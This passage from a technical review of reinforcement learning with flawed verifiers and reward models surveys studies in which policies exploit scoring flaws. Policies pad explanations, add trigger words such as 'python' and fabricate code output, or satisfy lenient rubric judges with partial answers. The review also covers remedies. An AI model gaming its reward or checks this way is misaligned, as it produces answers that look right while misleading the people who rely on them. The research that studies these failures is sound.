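The third row is the clearest case of exploitation. On decisions from rules that the policy had not seen, the proxy reward ended at 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The policy had learned to pad its explanations with more features. The average number cited rose during training from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other, though the explanations used fewer words. The verifier that checked only recall also encouraged padding, and its proxy reward ended at 0.974.

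The verifier that checked only the decision had the highest selection error but did less damage. Almost every answer stated the right decision and received the full reward, so the advantages were zero in 137 of the 150 steps and the policy learned almost nothing.

Some flawed verifiers did no measurable harm. One applied an outdated version of the rules with one rule missing. In the audit, leaving out the most important rule changed 10.1% of decisions, but the policies trained with the outdated verifier reached true rewards of 0.875 and 0.840, within the range for policies trained with the exact verifier. The outdated verifier gave many explanations the wrong score but usually ranked them correctly, and GRPO-style training depends mostly on the ranking. A language-model judge with a selection error of 0.090 also did no measurable harm in its single run, which ended at a true reward of 0.865.

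Arunkumar and colleagues fitted a formula to the loss of true reward relative to training with the exact verifier:

loss ≈ k · s · u,

where s is the selection error, measured on decisions from the training rules, and u is the share of steps that produced an update. The constant k was 1.81 for verifiers that scored too high on average, which the paper calls optimistic, and 0.77 for those that scored too low. With s = 0.2 and u = 0.5, the predicted loss is 0.18 for an optimistic verifier and 0.08 for a pessimistic one.

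These results replicated in direction, but the effects were smaller. The researchers rewrote the training code and repeated the experiment with different models, numerical precision and seeds. The verifier that encouraged padding reduced the true reward in all ten new runs, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. But the losses ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment, and the constants fell to 0.565 and 0.175. Changes to precision, adapter size and length of training did not explain the gap.

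The flawed verifier did more damage when Phi-3.5-mini had more preparatory training. The extra training raised the model's starting true reward from 0.672 to 0.764, and the loss from the flawed verifier rose from 0.017 to 0.087. A policy may need some competence at the task before it can exploit a flaw.

Even a sound metric may not reveal the damage on a different test. On real public access policies, the model that had learned to pad its answers got the highest average F₁, 0.779. It cited nearly every feature, which raises F₁ when most features are relevant, but its precision tied for the lowest of any model.

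### Random errors

The exploited verifier gave the same wrong score every time it saw the same kind of padding. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied the opposite case, a verifier whose errors are random once the answer's correctness is given. They summarised its quality as

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate,

where the false negative rate is the share of correct answers that the verifier rejects. If it accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, the average reward is 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.2 for a wrong one. J is the difference, 0.7.

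In their model of GRPO, the probability p of a wrong answer changes at a rate proportional to

−(J / σ) · p² · (1 − p)²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, wrong answers become rarer, however slowly. If J is zero, training has no direction, and if J is negative, it makes the policy worse. Rad and colleagues summarise this as noise changing the rate of learning but not its fate.

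Researchers tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems for 1,410 steps, with no KL penalty. Before training, the policy solved about 12.8% of the test problems on the first attempt.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
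| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The sign of J predicted the direction of learning. The runs were too short to show whether training with the noisy verifiers would eventually match training with the exact one. The theory predicts that it would not if there is a KL penalty, because the policy settles where the effect of the reward balances the penalty, and a smaller J weakens that effect.

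At the same J, false positives harm training more than false negatives do. One reason may be that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. When most answers are wrong, a verifier with no false positives rarely gives a reward, so each correct answer it rewards gets a large advantage.

Other experiments show limits to this tolerance. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when trained with rewards reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, although J was still 0.4. In Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment, the policy ended up worse than it started at the two higher noise levels. They applied noise to each of ten features separately, so a 15% noise level affected about 80% of explanations.

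### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

A verifier's error is systematic if it depends on the answer's content, such as its wording or its distance from the reference. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added such errors to an otherwise exact checker. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps to add and subtract decimal numbers, then tested them on 500 new problems.

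| Verifier | Qwen accuracy | OLMo accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common LaTeX marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts answers within 100% of the correct one | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
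| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

They distinguish three outcomes besides ideal training. In a delay, the true reward rises more slowly but ends near the level that exact rewards would produce. In a plateau, it rises but stops well short of that level. In a collapse, it eventually falls, often almost to zero.

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed the policies' improvement. When the verifier rejected a common format, the policies learned to avoid it and then improved as usual. In a more extreme test, the verifier rejected every correct answer in English, and Qwen learned to answer in Chinese.

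The tolerance for near-correct answers caused a plateau. On the pencil problem, 380 is 2.7% away from the correct answer, 370, so both tolerances would accept it. The wider one would even accept 79. By about step 50, the verifier accepted almost every wrong answer that the policies gave, so the reward gave them little signal for learning the final digits. In Rad and colleagues' terms, J had fallen almost to zero because the policies had moved to wrong answers that the verifier accepted.

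Rewarding answers that fall within a tolerance of the correct one can make accuracy fall, not just plateau. When Egashira and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, accuracy collapsed at every tolerance they tried except 0.01%. They suspect that the model could already give nearly correct answers, so it could earn the reward without improving. In another run, which used a variant of GRPO, accuracy levelled off, then declined after about step 200 as near-correct answers became more common.

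A reward that accepted fewer wrong answers at the start of training could also produce a worse policy. Keeping only the half of the tolerance above the correct answer, or only the half below it, led to lower final accuracy than keeping the full range, especially for OLMo. A one-sided tolerance probably teaches the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

### How often the policy reaches the flaw

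The words "Certainly" and "python" earned the same undeserved reward, but policies that learned to begin with "Certainly" still did the arithmetic, while those that learned to write "python" produced code and made up its output. To predict which triggers would cause this kind of harm, Egashira and colleagues defined a trigger's conditional advantage as the average true advantage of the answers that contain it. It is positive if those answers tend to be better than the policy's other answers to the same problem.

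They tested 51 three-word phrases as triggers, with one training run each. These four show the pattern:

| Phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to cause collapse. After training on "reason step by", the policy kept repeating its instructions instead of solving the problem. Rarer phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear before the policy could exploit them. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct reasoning, and accuracy levelled off once nearly every answer earned a reward.

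A policy cannot learn to exploit a flaw if its outputs never trigger it. The instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, and its accuracy rose as it would have under the exact verifier. The average reward from exploiting the flaw also matters. The base models did not exploit it when wrong answers containing "python" were rewarded only half the time. Those answers earned 0.5 on average, while a correct answer always earned 1.

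The collapse caused by "python" also shows why J cannot predict the effects of systematic errors. Because the verifier still accepted every correct answer, J could not fall below zero, yet accuracy fell far below its starting level. J compares the average rewards of correct and wrong answers, but the policy responded to the higher reward for one kind of wrong answer.

### Code tests that accept wrong programs

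Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors already present in MBPP, a public set of short Python tasks, whereas Egashira and colleagues introduced theirs deliberately. Each MBPP task comes with about three tests, which some wrong programs pass. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 tests per task. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 tasks for 400 steps, using the original tests as the reward in one set of runs and the extra tests in the other. Each set had five seeds.

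The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward during training. On new tasks, which Zhang scored with the extra tests, the two sets of policies differed by 0.20 points. The 95% upper bound on the loss from using the original tests was 0.75 points. Two other models, from DeepSeek and Llama, also showed no loss beyond the 1.5-point margin Zhang had fixed in advance.

Zhang also examined all 2,821 programs that earned a reward in the main experiment but failed the extra tests. About 48% were wrong. Most of the others failed because of defects in the extra tests or disagreements about what the task required. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests did not grow during training, and the untrained models already made the same kinds of error. Zhang concludes that the tests rewarded existing mistakes and did not cause the policy to learn new ones.

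The way GRPO assigns advantages helps explain why. If a correct program and a wrong one in the same group both pass, they receive the same advantage, so the reward does not favour the wrong one. The reward favours only wrong programs when no correct program in the group passes, which happened in about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program.

The same kind of tie held back the arithmetic policies, but the tolerance in arithmetic applied to every problem, so approximate answers could earn a reward throughout training. In MBPP, the initial audit found accepted wrong programs on only 77 of the 250 training tasks, and a wrong program had to contain a mistake specific to its task to be accepted.

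The result is reassuring only for short training of small models. The policies improved by about two or three points on new MBPP tasks, so a loss of 0.75 points would have been a substantial part of the gain. On the new tasks whose original tests were leaky, the policies trained on the original tests ended 1.6 points behind. However, this result came from an analysis Zhang had not planned and did not clearly replicate in the other models.

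### Process reward models as the only reward

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) tested replacing the answer key with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen process reward model. The product of the model's step scores was the only reward for training on mathematics problems.

| Policy and reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, answer key | 71.1% | 39.8% |
| 1.5B, process reward model | 31.2% | 14.2% |
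| 7B, answer key | 92.3% | 61.7% |
| 7B, process reward model | 92.0% | 61.0% |

GSM8K contains school word problems, and MATH-500 contains harder competition problems. Training the smaller policy on the process reward model gave less than half the accuracy of training it on the answer key. Gupta and Joshi list the GSM8K figures as a drop from 71.1% to 31.2%, but the figures come from two separate runs and do not show a policy losing 40 points during training.

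When Agrawal and colleagues tracked rewards on a set of hard problems, the process reward rose quickly while the share of correct answers stayed almost flat. The trained policy wrote structured, step-by-step solutions that looked nearly correct but contained a basic reasoning error, which may affect the whole solution.

The researchers also scored the solutions with a second process reward model, Math-Shepherd. The exploiting policy averaged 0.508 with the Qwen model and 0.033 with Math-Shepherd. A policy trained with the process reward model only when every sampled answer was wrong averaged 0.201 and 0.142. The first policy's high scores therefore depended heavily on the model used in training. Each policy answered fewer than 2% of these problems correctly, so the second policy's higher Math-Shepherd score is not evidence that it gave more correct answers.

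The 7-billion-parameter policy's performance barely fell. It may have produced enough correct solutions for the reward model to favour, or training may not have changed it enough to expose the reward model's flaws. Tiwari and colleagues used a small policy on much harder problems, and in their runs accuracy stayed near zero or fell to that level.

### Rubric judges that credit incomplete answers

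In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how often a policy gained credit for criteria it had not met. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions for five passes through the data. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in one set of runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in the other. A panel of three leading models from different companies checked the judges' decisions but was not used in training.

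Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge newly credited. They then calculated the share of these, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected. This measure probably understates the judge's errors, because it leaves out any credit that even one panel member accepted.

With the weaker judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The share also rose when the researchers trained 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies on medical questions with the weaker judge.

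The share of credited criteria that the judge credited wrongly can rise even if the judge makes no more mistakes. If it wrongly credits 39 criteria in each period while the number it correctly credits falls from 61 to 21, the share rises from 39% to 65%. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by measuring the share of all criteria that the training judge passes and a stronger judge rejects.

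The medical policy also got worse on a separate benchmark, HealthBench. Its score peaked at 0.293 at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its improvement over the starting policy. With the stronger judge, the score was still rising at the final check, where it reached 0.316.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36.0% of cases, an answer met only part of a criterion, such as giving one of two required facts. In 34.6%, the judge credited something that the answer had implied or left out. In the remaining 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or a general mention of the topic in place of the specific claim. Many of these answers are near-correct on the criterion, even if they are poor overall. The mix of mistakes barely changed during training or between judges, but the weaker judge made about seven times as many.

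A more accurate judge does not correct a poor rubric. Gupta and Joshi report that even when the stronger judge was used in training, judges who saw no rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) warns that when developers add up the scores for each criterion, a policy can learn to make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones.

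Policies do not find every weakness in a judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave rubric judges known biases and trained policies against them. Gupta and Joshi report that the policies began exploiting six of the eight biases between steps 68 and 478, and never exploited the other two. The policies took longer to start exploiting biases that had less to do with the task.

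### The pattern across 58 studies

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors published up to September 2026. They conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning. False positives that a policy can learn to trigger can make training plateau or collapse, even if they are rare at first. Systematic errors that the policy cannot exploit reduce accuracy gradually or do little measurable harm.

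Some of the reported collapses had nothing to do with near-correct answers. One policy was trained with a language-model judge that accepted generic openings, and 94.3% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:". In another experiment, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. Plausible wrong answers did less damage in a study that used a model's own mistakes as reference answers. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 1.5 points lower when 10% of the references were mistakes, and 9.8 points lower when all of them were.

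The evidence covers a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Few of the policies had more than 32 billion parameters, and most tasks were mathematical. Several important results depend on one seed or one pairing of policy and judge. The review found no training studies of verifiers for long tasks carried out by AI agents.

The reliance on Qwen matters because some Qwen models improve on familiar benchmarks even when the reward carries no information. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, while Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Part of the reason may be that Qwen had memorised test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could complete 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. An improvement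 on such a benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a flawed reward is harmless. Egashira and colleagues' results are more secure because they generated new arithmetic problems and found the same pattern in OLMo.

### What carries over to preference reward models

The review mostly leaves out preference reward models, but some of its findings should apply to them. A trained preference reward model normally gives the same answer the same score every time, so its errors are systematic, even if they began as careless labels. The tolerance for random noise therefore offers little reassurance. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of preference-based reinforcement learning in which label errors that depended on features of the examples significantly weakened a method designed to withstand noise.

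The two factors in Egashira and colleagues' experiments should matter here too. Before training, developers could measure how often the policy's answers contain a feature that the reward model overrates, such as an apology or a numbered list, and whether those answers are better or worse than the rest. This test has not yet been shown to work outside arithmetic.

The reassuring result from the MBPP tests is less likely to carry over to preference reward models, because it depended partly on tied scores. If the correct answer is 370, a reward model that scores 380 higher pushes the policy towards the wrong answer. It can keep doing so even after every answer is nearly correct, when a yes-or-no verifier with a tolerance would no longer provide a signal. Graded scores can also help, since a reward model that scores 370 slightly higher still rewards the policy for getting the answer exactly right.

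Selection error applies directly to preference reward models, because it needs only a ranking. But ordinary ranking accuracy often predicted PPO results poorly, and Arunkumar and colleagues had two advantages. Their test explanations included the padding that the policy later learned, and their verifiers ranged from almost perfect to no better than chance. An audit of a preference reward model would also need test answers containing the flaws that the policy could learn, which developers may not know in advance.

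The distinction between optimistic and pessimistic verifiers is harder to apply to reward models trained on preference data, because preferences determine only the differences between scores. For these models, it is more useful to ask which answers score too high relative to the policy's other answers to the same prompt.

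## Changes to reward and training that reduce exploitation

A reward model may overrate the wrong answer 380 because it was trained on too few close pairs, because it rewards irrelevant features, or because the policy now writes answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. Each fault needs a different remedy. Some remedies only limit how far the policy can exploit the faults, without fixing them.

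### Training on close wrong answers

Process reward models learn from labelled steps, most of which are correct. In PRM800K, a public dataset of labelled solutions, 73.1% of steps are correct, although only 14.2% of full solutions are. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that training a model to label each step separately on such data makes it too lenient. On PRMBench, a benchmark of step errors, Qwen's 7-billion-parameter process reward model accepted 69.3% of wrong steps and rejected only 4.3% of correct ones.

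The PRISM method trains on pairs of steps that follow the same partial solution. The Bradley-Terry loss pushes the correct step's score above the wrong one's. The existing labels supply about 26,000 pairs. Treating a later step from the same solution as a wrong next step brings the total to about 220,000 without new labels. In the pencil problem, "408 − 38 = 370" would count as wrong if the solution had not yet multiplied 17 by 24.

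These extra pairs are hard, but they do not contain errors like the one that separates 380 from 370. The early subtraction is correct, so the reward model learns the order of steps from the pair but not how to check arithmetic. PRISM also discards every pair in which the reward model scores the wrong step higher, on the grounds that such pairs are too difficult to learn from reliably. The discarded pairs include the mis-rankings that a policy could exploit.

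PRISM lowered the share of wrong steps accepted from 69.3% to 47.1% and raised the share of correct steps rejected from 4.3% to 12.7%. If 30% of candidate steps are correct, the share of accepted steps that are correct rises from 37% to 44%. Most of the improvement required both the pairwise loss and the extra pairs. The pairwise loss alone lowered the share of wrong steps accepted only to 61.1%, and the extra pairs with the ordinary loss lowered it only to 67.0%.

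Agrawal and colleagues then used each reward model to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy with GRPO. PRISM raised accuracy from 31.2% to 42.5% on GSM8K and from 14.2% to 15.8% on MATH-500, while results on two harder benchmarks fell by about a point or less. The baseline figures match those in *VeriGate*, where training on the answer key gave 71.1% on GSM8K and 39.8% on MATH-500. PRISM therefore closed about 28% of the gap between the baseline and answer-key training on GSM8K, and about 6% on MATH-500.

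Close wrong answers can also help to label the steps. The usual automatic method completes each partial solution several times and labels the latest step by the share of completions that end correctly. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, replace the completions with a calculation called CPMI. For a question q, a step s, the correct answer A and a set of wrong answers B, the step's label is based on

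log [p(A | q, s) / p(A | q)] − average of log [p(B | q, s) / p(B | q)],

where p is the probability that a language model gives to an answer. Suppose that the model starts by giving 370 and 380 a probability of 20% each. A step that raises 370 to 40% and lowers 380 to 10% scores log 2 − log 0.5, or 1.39. A step that raises both to 30% scores zero. The method can therefore separate the two final subtractions sharply, but may give no credit to the correct multiplication if it makes both answers equally more likely.

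The wrong answers come from the model's own samples. If it keeps answering correctly, the researchers create wrong answers through small edits, such as reversing a sign or swapping an operator. The contrast with wrong answers was essential. A process reward model trained on labels from the first term alone had an AUC of 0.419 for separating correct from wrong steps, worse than chance, compared with 0.765 when the labels used both terms.

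CPMI took 84% less time than the usual method and generated 98% fewer tokens, with a similar AUC (0.765 compared with 0.759). But Lee and colleagues tested the resulting reward model only in best-of-n selection and did not train a policy against it. Bukharin and colleagues' adversarial training also adds wrong answers that the reward model scores too highly to the data, though their search steers away from near-correct ones.

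### Removing meaningless score differences

A reward model is oversensitive if it gives different scores to equally good answers. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, illustrate this with the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". These are some of the scores from an older Skywork reward model:

| Answer | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Yes | −1.3 |
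| Barbora Strýcová | Yes | −1.7 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Yes | −8.2 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Yes | −15.4 |
| Jack Sock | No | −18.8 |
| Robert Farah | Yes | −19.3 |
| Martina Hingis | No | −21.9 |

Djokovic scores 18 points higher than Farah, although both won titles that year. Sock, who did not win, scores half a point higher than Farah. A policy trained on these scores would learn to prefer the singles champion to a doubles champion far more strongly than it would learn to avoid a false answer.

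Ordinary ranking accuracy ignores differences between equally good answers, so the researchers propose two measures. Both treat a score difference of at most ε as a tie:

- discriminative ability is the probability that the better of two answers scores more than ε higher;
- specificity is the probability that two equally good answers score within ε of each other.

With ε = 3, the Skywork model's discriminative ability on the Wimbledon prompt is 83.3% and its specificity is 25%.

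Viswanathan and colleagues remove the meaningless differences by first estimating how uncertain each score is. They score every answer four more times with dropout, which randomly switches off 2% of the network's units, and measure how much the score varies. They then calculate the probability that two scores differ by less than a margin Δ, and group answers so that this probability passes a threshold for every pair in a group. Each answer's reward becomes its group's rank, which is a whole number.

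For this Skywork model, Δ was 10. If dropout barely changed the scores in the table, Djokovic, Strýcová and Hsieh would form one group, and Cabal, Farah, Sock and Hingis another. The reward would no longer favour Djokovic over Hsieh, but the two true answers in the second group would receive the same reward as the two false ones.

A near-correct answer in the same group as a correct one earns the same reward. This helps if the reward model had scored the near-correct answer higher, but hurts if it had scored the correct one higher. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, the best policy gives the correct answer, 370, 4.3% of the time when 380 leads by 0.2 points and 71.1% of the time when 370 leads by the same margin. If the two answers tie, they keep their starting ratio of one to three, so the policy is correct 25% of the time. Even with tied scores, the policy may move further towards 380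 during training, because 380 starts out more common.

Viswanathan and colleagues prove that a well-chosen threshold can remove oversensitivity without losing any discriminative ability, but they assume that errors in the scores are smaller than half the gap between quality levels. Under that assumption, a worse answer never outscores a better one, so the proof does not cover the case where the answer 380 outscores the better answer 370.

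On the Ties items in RewardBench 2, the method raised specificity for all four reward models and lowered discriminative ability. The last column shows how often every correct answer scored strictly above every wrong one:

| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | All correct above all wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% → 97.4% | 42.4% → 52.5% | 99.0% → 74.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% → 96.0% | 45.2% → 50.4% | 88.2% → 67.7% |
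| GRM | 97.0% → 82.6% | 41.4% → 78.5% | 83.3% → 35.3% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% → 85.4% | 35.4% → 56.0% | 68.6% → 36.3% |

With Skywork V1, discriminative ability falls by less than two points on average, but on about a quarter of the items at least one wrong answer now ties with or beats a correct one. Those ties probably involve the closest wrong answers.

The results from reinforcement learning are better than these figures suggest. A controlled test used a reward model trained on data in which 80% of the pairs compared a correct answer with a wrong one and 20% favoured hedging words such as "possibly". A policy trained on the raw scores improved at first, then hedged increasingly and became less correct. Grouping the scores curbed the hedging and preserved most of the gain in correctness.

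They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on each of the four public reward models, using two KL penalties and three seeds. Across 24 comparisons on mathematics and instruction following, grouped rewards were better by more than one standard deviation in ten and not significantly worse in any. However, with Skywork V2 and the stronger penalty, average accuracy on MATH fell from 51.6% to 33.4% because one of the three runs collapsed. This drop did not count as significant because the collapse made the spread between seeds so large. The method also did not always improve on the untrained policy. With GRM and the weaker penalty, it raised accuracy on MATH from 39.5% to 45.9%, but the policy had started at 47.2%.

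The extra scoring slowed training by about 15%.

### Combining a verifier with a reward model

Verifiers and mathematics reward models tend to make opposite errors. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) compared them on 750 solutions to problems whose answers are hard to check automatically. The best rule-based verifier accepted no wrong solutions but rejected 31.6% of correct ones. The reward model AceMath-7B-RM, with a threshold of 1, rejected only 8.3% of correct solutions but accepted 46.4% of wrong ones.

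Their method, HERO, uses the verifier to divide a group of solutions into accepted and rejected. The reward model then ranks the solutions within each part. If r is a solution's reward-model score, and min and max are the lowest and highest scores in its part, its reward is

c + w · (2 · (r − min) / (max − min) − 1),

where c is 1 for accepted solutions and 0 for rejected ones. The half-width w is small, so the ranges cannot overlap. With w = 0.05, accepted solutions earn between 0.95 and 1.05 and rejected ones between −0.05 and 0.05.

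Suppose the correct answer is 370 and a group contains four solutions. The reward model scores the two ending in 370 at 2.0 and 1.6, the one ending in 380 at 2.2, and the one ending in 79 at 0. A policy trained on these raw scores would learn to favour 380. Under HERO, the correct solutions receive rewards of 1.05 and 0.95, the solution ending in 380 receives 0.05, and the one ending in 79 receives −0.05.

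HERO provides a training signal even when the verifier gives every solution in a group the same verdict, whereas a yes-or-no reward would give them all an advantage of zero. It also gives each prompt a weight between 0.5 and 2, depending on how widely the reward-model scores for that prompt vary.

Tao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy with each kind of reward on 2,000 problems. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on four easy-to-verify and two hard-to-verify test sets.

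| Training problems | Test problems | Reward model only | Verifier only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | Easy to verify | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
| Easy to verify | Hard to verify | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Hard to verify | Easy to verify | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 |
| Hard to verify | Hard to verify | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |

HERO had the highest average in every row and in tests with a second policy, OctoThinker-8B. GPT-4o judged the hard-to-verify answers, so those results are less certain. HERO's advantage over the reward model alone shrinks to 1.7 and 2.8 points when the training problems are hard to verify. On those problems the verifier rejects most solutions, so the reward model does nearly all the ranking.

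Much of HERO's benefit comes from grading the rejected solutions. The policy trained on easy-to-verify problems reached 68.4% accuracy on the hard-to-verify test when only rejected solutions received graded rewards, 65.2% when only accepted solutions did, and 73.2% when both did. HERO therefore gains from partial credit, which Shang and colleagues found can make a policy stall on incomplete answers. HERO reduces that risk by keeping partial credit far below the reward for a correct solution.

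The limit works only when the group contains an accepted solution. If half the solutions end in 380 and half in 79, their rewards are 0.05 and −0.05. Standard GRPO turns these into advantages of +1 and −1, so training reinforces 380 as strongly as it would a correct answer. This may help the policy find the right method, or it may make 380 so common that the policy seldom produces the correct answer, 370.

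HERO needs reference answers and runs both scorers throughout training. The HERO preprint, *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), warns that an unreliable verifier will put solutions in the wrong part and that a policy may still exploit the reward model's remaining biases. With the 5% tolerance from the pencil problem, for example, the verifier would accept both 370 and 380, and the reward model would again decide which earned more. HERO can also reward right answers that the policy reached by guessing or skipping steps. *FAPO* (2025) reports rates of up to 50% for such answers.

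### Scoring each sentence

One false sentence in a ten-sentence answer may barely change its overall score. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an answer stating that George Orwell wrote *1984* in 1949. The supporting document gives 1949 only as the publication year, and Orwell wrote the novel earlier. A scorer that compares the answer with the document may easily accept the wrong date.

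The thinking-supervised reward model first predicts whether the documents support a sentence, then writes out its reasoning, and finally predicts whether the sentence is true. For the training data, one annotator labelled each sentence for support, and another checked its truth and wrote a short explanation. The dataset covers 93,322 sentences in answers to search queries, and 13.1% of the sentences are wrong.

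The model is still poor at finding errors. Its F1 score on wrong sentences is 0.345, compared with 0.319 for a model trained only on sentence labels and 0.256 for one trained on whole answers. F1 combines the share of wrong sentences that the model flags with the share of flagged sentences that are wrong. If the two shares were equal, the model would flag about a third of the wrong sentences, and about two thirds of the sentences it flagged would be correct.

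The label imbalance made training harder. When Ma and colleagues continued training the reward model with reinforcement learning, its F1 on wrong sentences improved only after they gave it extra reward for catching errors.

They then used it to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen policy with GRPO. Because a short, safe answer can be true but useless, they also tried adding the score of a preference model to each sentence's reward. GPT-4.1 judged the results on 94 difficult search queries and 100 questions from CRUD, a Chinese question-answering dataset:

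| Reward | Fully correct, search | Correct sentences, search | Fully correct, CRUD | Correct sentences, CRUD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 48 of 94 | 88.8% | 66 of 100 | 90.8% |
| Preference only | 53 | 86.7% | 76 | 91.8% |
| Sentence correctness only | 50 | 88.8% | 84 | 89.5% |
| Both | 59 | 91.6% | 86 | 94.9% |

Using sentence scores alone as the reward made almost no difference on the difficult queries. Combining them with preferences produced the best result on every measure, although a lead of six answers out of 94 could be due to chance. The combined reward also won more usefulness comparisons on the search queries than either reward alone.

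Because GRPO receives a separate reward for each sentence, it can discourage the sentence with the wrong date without discouraging the rest of the answer. This method needs human labels and a lot of compute. The scorer is a 32-billion-parameter model that has to write out its reasoning, and training it with reinforcement learning took about 24 hours on 128 GPUs.

### Keeping the reward current with the policy

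In the apology case described earlier, the policy kept exploiting the same flaw because the reward model stayed fixed. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes a method called R2M, which updates the reward model after every policy update and needs no new labels.

R2M gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states. An attention module extracts information from those states and mixes it with the reward model's own representation of the answer. At first the mixture contains only the reward model's representation, and the weight on the policy's states then rises gradually to at most 30% or 40%.

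After each policy update, R2M trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt, treating the first as preferred and the second as rejected. A second term in the loss spreads the scores of similar answers further apart. R2M updates only the attention module and the final scoring layer, which keeps the extra computation small.

Hidden states are useful because they differ when a policy exploits its reward. The researchers sorted answers to 100 prompts by hand into exploiting and normal ones, then compared the policy's hidden states. The average similarity was 0.67 among exploiting answers, 0.75 among normal answers, and 0.45 between the two groups.

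In training runs with GRPO, R2M raised the Llama-3-8B policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, from 29.5% to 35.6%. Updating only the final layer, without the hidden states, gave 32.0%. On summaries of Reddit posts, R2M raised a smaller policy's win rate from 75.2% to 81.0%. The reward model's accuracy on a public preference test set also improved, from 72.3% to 78.6%.

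These gains do not show that R2M would have stopped the apologies. R2M takes its training labels from its own scores, so if the answer with an apology scores highest, the update treats that answer as preferred. Likewise, if R2M mistakenly scored 380 above 370, it would train on that mistake unless the hidden states had already changed the ranking. The experiments used a language model to judge general preference and did not test factual or arithmetic errors.

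The term that spreads scores apart also works against the grouping method. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* argues that random noise in the scores averages out over many answers. But a bias towards numbered layouts does not average out, because it pushes the scores in the same direction every time.

New labels on the policy's current answers avoid this circularity, and Razin and colleagues' reward models ranked the policy's answers more accurately after training on such answers. These labels need not be prohibitively expensive. R2M's chat experiments sampled 6,400 groups of eight answers. At Lambert's estimates, labelling one pair from each group would cost about $6,400 or more with human annotators and less than $64 with an AI labeller.

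New labels help only if annotators notice the error, so giving annotators answer keys or more time to check would be more useful for close pairs. Zhang and colleagues' refined rubrics are another way to concentrate effort on the highest-scoring answers.

### Limiting how far the policy optimises

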